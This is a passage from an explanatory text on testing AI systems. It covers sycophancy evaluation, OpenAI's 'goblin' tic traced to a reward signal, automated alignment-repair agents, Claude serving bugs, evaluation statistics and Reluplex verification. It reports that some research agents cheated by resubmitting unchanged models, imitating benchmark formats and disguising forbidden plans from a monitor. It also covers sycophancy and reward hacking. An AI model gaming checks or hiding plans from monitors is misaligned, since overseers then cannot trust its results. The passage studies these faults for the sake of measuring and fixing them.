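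A delay also gives staff time to turn a vague impression into a test. The testers had complained about tone, so staff could have written a hundred questions, each in two versions with the user favouring opposite answers, and checked whether the model sided with the user both times. Like CheckList's invariance tests, this needs no labelled answers. Running it on the old and new models would have shown whether the update made the model side with users more often.

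OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. If it keeps the promise to block launches, it will have trouble learning how often its testers raise false alarms, because it won't see how the blocked updates would have behaved after release. Testing those updates further would help.

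Flattery is now easier to measure. Wu and colleagues report that Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.60 for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, and its predecessor Opus 5 at 1.77. Each score is an average over about 4,000 automated investigations. OpenAI also describes using language models as judges to find problems that nobody has listed, by looking for shifts in users' mood during a conversation. A person who becomes steadily more discouraged may not complain, but the change can still point to a fault in the replies.

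### From a rise in "goblin" to a reward signal

The other habit was much less serious, and OpenAI's inquiry into it went further. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the growing use of creature metaphors through several versions of GPT-5. ChatGPT gave the explanation "because ovens are filthy little goblins" to a user quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

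The inquiry began after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time. The company has not published the underlying rates, so both words may still have been rare.

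The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysts found where it was concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, called Nerdy, had a system prompt telling the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives a comparison of their rates:

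(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. This gave OpenAI a reason to investigate the Nerdy personality, but it did not show that training was responsible. The prompt itself asked for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may talk about fantasy games more than others do.

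OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not, so differences in subject could no longer explain the result. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, because it gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

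That percentage is a share of datasets and does not measure how much higher the scores were. If creature words had no effect on the scores, they would come out ahead in about half the datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with creature words ahead in 16. If the datasets were independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time, and less often with more datasets. The effect was therefore probably real.

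The signal may have favoured playful writing in general, with goblins just being common in playful replies. Removing the word "goblin" from a reply and scoring it again would test this, much as DeGrave and colleagues tested X-ray networks by exchanging markers. The answer makes little difference to the effect on training, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a highly rated reply more likely, including words that didn't affect the rating.

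Even a weak preference can become strong over many updates. If each update multiplies the odds of using a word by 1.01, the odds rise about twentyfold after 300 updates.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. This is plausible because the model uses the same weights in both cases, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can easily make it more likely under others.

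The same proportional rise can add very different numbers of mentions. If goblin mentions tripled from 0.78% to 2.34% of Nerdy replies and from 0.01% to 0.03% of other replies, nearly all the new mentions in two equal-sized samples would be in the Nerdy one.

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit. Reinforcement learning made creature words more common in the model's outputs, and some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning. Training on them made the model even more likely to use those words. In the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

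A simple word count is not enough, as the frogs show. Wu and colleagues propose reporting both the share of responses that contain an expression and the share in which a reader judges it unnecessary or inappropriate. A response that mentions goblins while discussing a fantasy novel would count towards the first figure but probably not the second.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy responses left out. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

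Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that let users switch the instruction off. In May, TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes* (2026) reported a conversation about a presentation in which ChatGPT mentioned a "spreadsheet goblin" and a "file-format goblin". The writer added a ban to his own settings. The changes to training came too late for GPT-5.5, so his experience does not show that they failed.

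### What a retraining run could show

OpenAI's evidence is consistent. The rise was concentrated where the suspected reward applied, the reward favoured the words on matched tasks, and the habit grew during training. But all of this evidence comes from observing a model trained with the reward, so another cause, such as a general preference for informal language, could have contributed to the rise outside Nerdy.

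A direct test would train two models from the same checkpoint, with the same data and random seeds, and leave the Nerdy reward out of one. If goblins still became more common in the model trained without it, something other than the reward would be responsible. Hugging Face confirmed the fault in SmolLM3 with a paired comparison like this. To measure the feedback loop as well, OpenAI would need four runs, one for each combination of training with or without the reward and with or without creature words in the fine-tuning data. Its post reports no such runs. Because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, a later model without goblins would not show which change had worked.

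There is little evidence about later models. OpenAI's post covers models only up to GPT-5.5, and Wu and colleagues, whose review covers releases up to 1 October 2026, found few comparable measurements of verbal habits in the newest models. They mention a September note from OpenAI about awkward phrasing and stock terms in GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but the note gives only selected examples and doesn't report how often these habits occur.

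Researchers have run some controlled experiments on smaller models. Prompted by the goblins, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* when a habit learned under one system prompt appears under others. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on replies that always included the word "goblin". Each training run used one of 15 system prompts, and they then tested the trained model under the others.

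When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to other prompts. The 8-billion-weight model mentioned goblins in 60.1% of replies under that prompt and in 50.5% under others. A more distinctive training prompt tended to confine the habit. With a persona called Playful Mentor, the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under others.

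This need not conflict with OpenAI's finding, even though Nerdy was also a playful mentor, because Zhao and colleagues subtract one rate from the other, while OpenAI compared proportional increases. A habit can triple under every prompt and still be far more common under one of them, as the 78-fold difference suggests this one was.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character which influences its behaviour under every prompt. If a training prompt produces a similar character, training changes the default, and the habit spreads. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal activity under each prompt with its activity under no prompt. The more the two differed, the less the habit spread to other prompts (average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models).

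They also tested a remedy, penalising the model during training for changing how it replied when it had no system prompt. In the 8-billion-weight model trained as a helpful assistant, mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the habit remained under the training prompt. A similar penalty might have confined ChatGPT's goblin mentions to the Nerdy personality. However, these experiments used small models and mostly taught the habit by example, whereas the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward.

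### Automated repair of ten known faults

OpenAI needed several months and more than one inquiry to find the source of the goblins. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study of August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked how much of the repair work a language model could do by itself once people had defined the fault. They studied ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the user wants. A revised version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

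For each fault, four agents first surveyed published methods. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to improve a small open model with 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code, and the agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the model, and all five agents could see the results before trying again. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

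Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75% of the gap. The researchers combined benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies n values and takes the nth root. Results of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%, so an agent could not score well if it neglected one benchmark.

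The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data. The researchers also rejected a method if its whole 95% confidence interval for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions lay below the original model's score, so methods that caused small losses could pass.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the faults in almost all Petri tests. The agents mostly refined known techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals relied on one published idea, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

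Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best method closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. The best human proposal came much closer, and Anthropic puts Claude's best method only 20% ahead of it.

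The contest was unequal because the human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that result could have adjusted the method and tried again.

Taking the best of many attempts also inflates a score. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would on average be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say the comparison is not direct. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

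Another experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the 65% is a Petri score, which the agent had been trying to raise, so it may overstate the improvement in other situations.

A monitor reviewed 1,601 attempts by agents and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognise it. The monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8 and could miss cheating that left no sign in an agent's reasoning or actions, so 2.4% is a minimum.

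The agents need a benchmark before they can start, and for a new habit there may be none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also warns that automated research may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a model that still has the fault. Chen and colleagues reply that their study is less exposed to this because it uses benchmarks fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, to decide whether a repair has worked. This protects against persuasive but mistaken arguments, but not against a measure that itself rewards the fault, as user ratings did with GPT-4o.

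## Two periods of degraded output from Claude

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had got worse. Both times, Anthropic traced the complaints to faults outside the trained weights. A model reaches its users through other software, which sends requests to servers, does the arithmetic, picks each token, stores the conversation and adds standing instructions. A fault in any of these steps can make a sound model give bad answers, so testers need to check the whole system.

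Anthropic published an account of each episode, but outsiders cannot check most of the dates and percentages in these accounts. A user also analysed the second episode using his own logs, and his findings agree only partly with Anthropic's.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes these faults:

| Fault | Began | Models | Fixed or rolled back |
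|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| Stray characters appeared in replies | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Token selection went wrong | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 to 12 September |

The first fault sent some short requests to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens, where they got worse answers. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

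A fault in a small share of requests can reach many users. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of getting a bad reply, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of getting at least one. The actual errors came in runs, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other.

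The second fault was a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic's release process now includes a check for unexpected characters.

### How the likeliest token can disappear

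The third fault was in the step that turns probabilities into text. After the model gives every token a probability, a program discards the unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense, then picks one of the rest at random, favouring the more likely ones. Top-k selection keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p selection, which Anthropic uses, adds tokens in order from the most likely until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

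Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Top-k with k = 2 keeps the first two, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 0.71 and 0.29. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three. Both methods depend on which tokens rank highest, so a program that implements top-p can use a top-k operation to find them.

In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the program should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision.

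Claude's probabilities are in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has eight significant binary digits. Between 0.25 and 0.5, it can represent only multiples of 1/512, so 0.4000 becomes 205/512, or about 0.4004. The TPU's own arithmetic uses 32 bits, so the compiler, which translates the engineers' program into instructions for the chip, may run some steps at the higher precision to save time.

In a simplified example, one step computes the highest probability in 16 bits and gets 0.4004. The next step keeps only tokens whose 32-bit probability is at least 0.4004. The most likely token has a 32-bit probability of 0.4000, so the program discards it. Anthropic describes a mismatch of this kind, in which operations at different precisions identified different tokens as the most likely, and the program sometimes dropped the most likely token altogether.

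On 26 August 2025 Anthropic released new selection code that dealt with the mismatch, and removed the old workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler fault in a different operation, approximate top-k.

An approximate method saves time by not ranking every token. It might divide the tokens into groups, keep the most likely token in each group and rank only those. This never drops the most likely token overall, but it can drop the second most likely if the two share a group. Anthropic had accepted small errors among the least likely tokens in return for speed. But the compiler fault sometimes made the operation return completely wrong results. This happened only with certain models and batch sizes.

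The fault was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that triggered the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Since both should give the same answer, the ordinary processor's output served as a test oracle.

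During the investigation, Anthropic found that exact top-k was no longer much slower than the approximation. It switched to the exact operation, moved some other steps to 32-bit precision, and accepted a minor loss of efficiency. Exact top-k is also easier to test, because its output can be checked against the k largest numbers in the list, while a tester of the approximate version has to decide how many errors are acceptable.

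### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the system, and gives the new version to a small group of users. Anthropic says its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes one wrong token may correct itself and still pass the task, but a user will notice a Thai word in an English sentence.

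The company also did not run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. An evaluation sent to the right servers cannot detect that some users' requests are going to the wrong ones. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad replies. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in how requests were distributed across the servers.

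In *Model output quality* (2025), its log of the incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to identify and isolate the three faults. On 9 September the log listed two of them as resolved. Three days later Anthropic added that one of the two, the top-k fault, had also affected Opus 3. It had made the connection after noticing user reports consistent with that fault. Engineers never reproduced the top-k fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution.

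Anthropic also developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and promised to run evaluations continuously on the live system.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes it to three changes in the software around the model and says that developers who used Claude directly through its programming interface were unaffected.

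Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting influences how much it writes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could change the setting back, but most kept the default. After complaints, Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April and said that lowering it had been the wrong trade-off.

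This change worked as intended. Tests had detected the loss of quality, and Anthropic had judged it worth the time saved. Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that the problems lay in the surrounding software, not the models. That is right, but the mistake in this case was misjudging what users wanted.

The next change did contain a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model can see why it made a particular edit. On 26 March Anthropic released an update to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour away. The update was meant to delete old reasoning once, when the user returned, but the program went on deleting it at every subsequent turn, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

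The fault got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short test would not include. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the fault in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. They later gave the faulty code to two Claude models for review. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

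On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt limiting the model to 25 words between tool uses, and to 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

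Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, to release changes more slowly if they might reduce quality, and to have more staff use the exact public version. The evaluations promised in 2025 might not have caught the caching fault, because the servers were correctly following instructions from the program on the user's side to delete the reasoning.

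### A user's audit of 6,852 sessions

By April some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. According to TechRadar, Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chip company AMD, wrote on GitHub that Claude Code could not be trusted with complex engineering. Her post drew on logs from 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik, who published it in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* under his user name, benvanik (2026).

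The logs contain 234,760 uses of tools, such as reading or editing a file. They show a clear change in how Claude worked:

| | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A programmer who edits a file without reading it is more likely to break something, although reading more files doesn't guarantee a good edit.

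benvanik also estimated the length of Claude's reasoning. The median fell from about 2,200 characters per block to 720 in late February, a drop of 67%, and to about 600 after 12 March. The analysis blames an update that hid the reasoning from users, which spread to all sessions in the second week of March, just as the complaints grew.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this update changed only the display and had no effect on how much the model reasoned. He said the reasoning missing from the logs had probably influenced the analysis. He named two other changes that might explain the fall: the lower default effort, which he dated to 3 March, and a change on 9 February that let the new Opus 4.6 set how long it reasoned.

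The audit and Anthropic's account both show Claude Code getting worse in March, which fits the timing of the lower effort setting. They differ on when the decline began. By the week of 16 February, Claude was reading only 2.8 files per edit, more than two weeks before the first change on Anthropic's April list. Hidden reasoning cannot explain the late-February estimate, because all the reasoning was still visible in the logs until 4 March. The change of 9 February fits the earlier decline better, but Anthropic's April account does not mention it. The audit provides little evidence about the other two faults, because it ended six days after the caching fault began and two weeks before the length limit was introduced.

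The logs do not prove that the February change did harm. A model that chooses how long to reason may write less on easy steps without doing worse on hard ones. All the sessions came from a few related projects, and in early March the user went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more. Claude itself wrote the analysis, which reports that a program for catching phrases Claude used to make excuses or stop early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user had built that program in response to particular incidents, so it was bound to find more of these phrases in the later period.

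A fairer test would give the February and March versions the same tasks. Anthropic could do this, but users could not, because the company had replaced the earlier version.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a small loss

Suppose that a change lowers the share of tasks a model solves from 80% to 77%. Users who rely on it all day may well notice, but a test can easily miss the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed. If each version gets its own random sample of tasks, it becomes

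n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The terms in square brackets measure how much single results vary. For a fall from 80% to 77%,

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.0009 ≈ 2,940

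tasks for each version. Because the formula squares the difference between the rates, a fall half as large needs about four times as many tasks. With only 500 tasks per version, the success rate would have to fall by about 7.5 points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

Running both versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed, because tasks that are hard for both no longer add noise. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses a method published by the statistician Quinn McNemar in 1947, which counts only the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each should succeed on about half of these tasks.

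Suppose 6.5% of tasks flip from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right. The success rate again falls by 3 points, but the sum in square brackets shrinks from 0.337 to about 0.10, and about 870 tasks are enough. The tester would expect around 57 tasks to flip from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 0.3% of the time.

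When Kübler and colleagues ran the same open model twice with the same command, 1.3% of the results flipped, and harmless changes of hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice to 256 gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Different hardware may add numbers in a different order, and a tiny difference can change a token and then the rest of the answer. These flips went about equally in both directions, so the test correctly detected no fall. It did detect a real fall of 0.79 points, measured on 25,282 tasks, when the researchers ran part of the model at lower precision.

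Tests of agents are noisier still. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a standard set of programming tasks and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on one benchmark differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Either effect could hide a loss like the one from the length limit, or be mistaken for one.

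Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or evaluations it used to get its 3% figure. With 20 evaluations and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a drop when nothing is wrong. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models lost 3% on the same evaluation. Removing the limit was a sensible precaution either way, since the main benefit of keeping it was shorter replies.

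Running more tasks would have been an impractical way to find the misrouted requests. If the wrong servers lowered the success rate from 80% to 60%, the overall rate would fall by only 0.16 points, because 0.8% of requests were affected. Detecting that drop would take nearly a million tasks per version. Sending tasks directly to each type of server would reveal the 20-point gap with about 80 tasks on each, but an engineer would first have to think of testing short requests on servers meant for long ones.

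## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks checked by proof

Unlike testing, formal verification can cover every input in a mathematically defined set, even an infinite one. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied it to a group of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved most of the properties they checked and found that some were false.

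### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

The system, ACAS Xu, tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Since that may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, they also trained neural networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes, to give the same advice.

The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, about 13,000 weights, and five inputs:

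- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

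These networks have a better test oracle than most, because the table contains the intended advice. But the table has a finite number of entries, while the inputs vary continuously, so a network could give bad advice between entries. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had passed every one, the 3/n rule would only give an upper bound of two in a million on the failure rate, and only for encounters like the simulated ones.

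### Two properties as inequalities

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the networks should have. Property 1 is that if the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then y_clear ≤ 1,500

Property 3 is that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advice is not "clear of conflict". At least one other advisory must have a lower score:

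if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then y_clear > the lowest of the other four scores

The angles are in radians, so a ψ of 3.10 or more means that the intruder's heading is almost exactly opposite.

To check a property, a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the property's conditions but not its conclusion. For property 1, that would be a distant, slow intruder for which y_clear is above 1,500. Finding a counterexample shows that the property is false. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the conditions.

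### Searching for a counterexample

Most of the computation in a ReLU network consists of weighted sums, which can be written as linear equations. A standard algorithm called the simplex method can find values that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities, or show that none exist. It can't handle ReLUs directly, because each ReLU follows one linear rule for positive sums and another for negative ones.

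Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, extends the simplex method to deal with this. It gives every unit two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the output, and temporarily lets their values break the rule that relates them. It then fixes these violations one at a time. If the same unit keeps needing fixes, the program splits the problem into two cases: either the sum is at least zero and the output equals it, or the sum is at most zero and the output is zero.

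A network with two units shows how this works. Let a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Suppose we want to know whether y can be 0.5. The search starts with every variable at zero and raises y to 0.5. One of the two ReLU outputs must then be 0.5, and the program picks the first. That output no longer matches its input, a − b, which is still zero. Raising a to 0.5 fixes the mismatch. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, so its output correctly stays at zero. The program has found that y can be 0.5, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, without splitting.

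Now suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to compute interval bounds, the lowest and highest values that each quantity could take. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second does too, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both units to output 1 at once, although a − b and b − a cannot both be positive.

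Splitting on the sign of a − b removes the slack:

- If a ≥ b, then y = (a − b) + 0, which is at most 1.
- If a ≤ b, then y = 0 + (b − a), which is at most 1.

The true maximum is 1, reached when a = 1 and b = 0. Neither case allows y to exceed 1.5, so the property holds.

One split was enough here because it settled both units. In the worst case, every unit needs its own split and each unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 units would produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided nearly all of these cases by recalculating the bounds after every split. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units fixed the state of all the others.

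### What Reluplex proved and disproved

The table gives the results for all ten properties. Some of them apply to only one network or leave out a few.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score for "clear" stays low if the intruder is distant and slow | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. "Clear" is never the worst advisory in the same conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
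| 3. Not "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Not "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead, flying away but slower | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. A particular advisory throughout a given region | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
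| 8. "Clear" or "weak left" if vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

Reluplex settled 166 of the 171 combinations of property and network, proving the property in 130 and finding a counterexample in 36. Earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

The verifier's counterexample to property 8 was an input where the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same kind of discrepancy, so the counterexample confirmed a known fault. The proofs of properties 3 and 4 were more informative, because no number of simulations could have established that these properties hold throughout their regions.

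Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the advice. Proof time depended heavily on the size of the changes. For one input, a proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

### Why the problem is hard in theory

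Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete when the property consists of linear inequalities. This means that a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C".

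The proof turns any such formula into a network. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate the clause above:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 or more, the ReLU gives zero and the output is 1. If all three are false, the output is 0. The network adds the outputs for all the clauses, and extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The total can then equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

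This worst-case result means that any verifier will probably be very slow on some networks, but not necessarily on the ones engineers care about. In a recent competition, four tools even solved all 100 networks made from 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

### Progress since 2017

That competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verification tools every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that 8 teams competed on 25 benchmarks, each a set of related networks and properties. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

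ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks, now with properties 1 to 4 checked on all 45 networks. Three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, including the five that Reluplex had failed to settle. The property held in 139 combinations and failed in 47. The tools ran on GPUs, so better methods account for only part of the improvement over Reluplex.

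The most successful tools replace interval bounds with linear ones, which keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If the sum s going into a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the output is never above the straight line (s + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. In the small example, this gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a and b cancel, which gives the exact maximum without any splitting. Larger networks still need splits, but fewer, and a GPU can work on many cases at once.

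The next table gives a selection of the 2026 benchmarks, with the results of the best tool on each.

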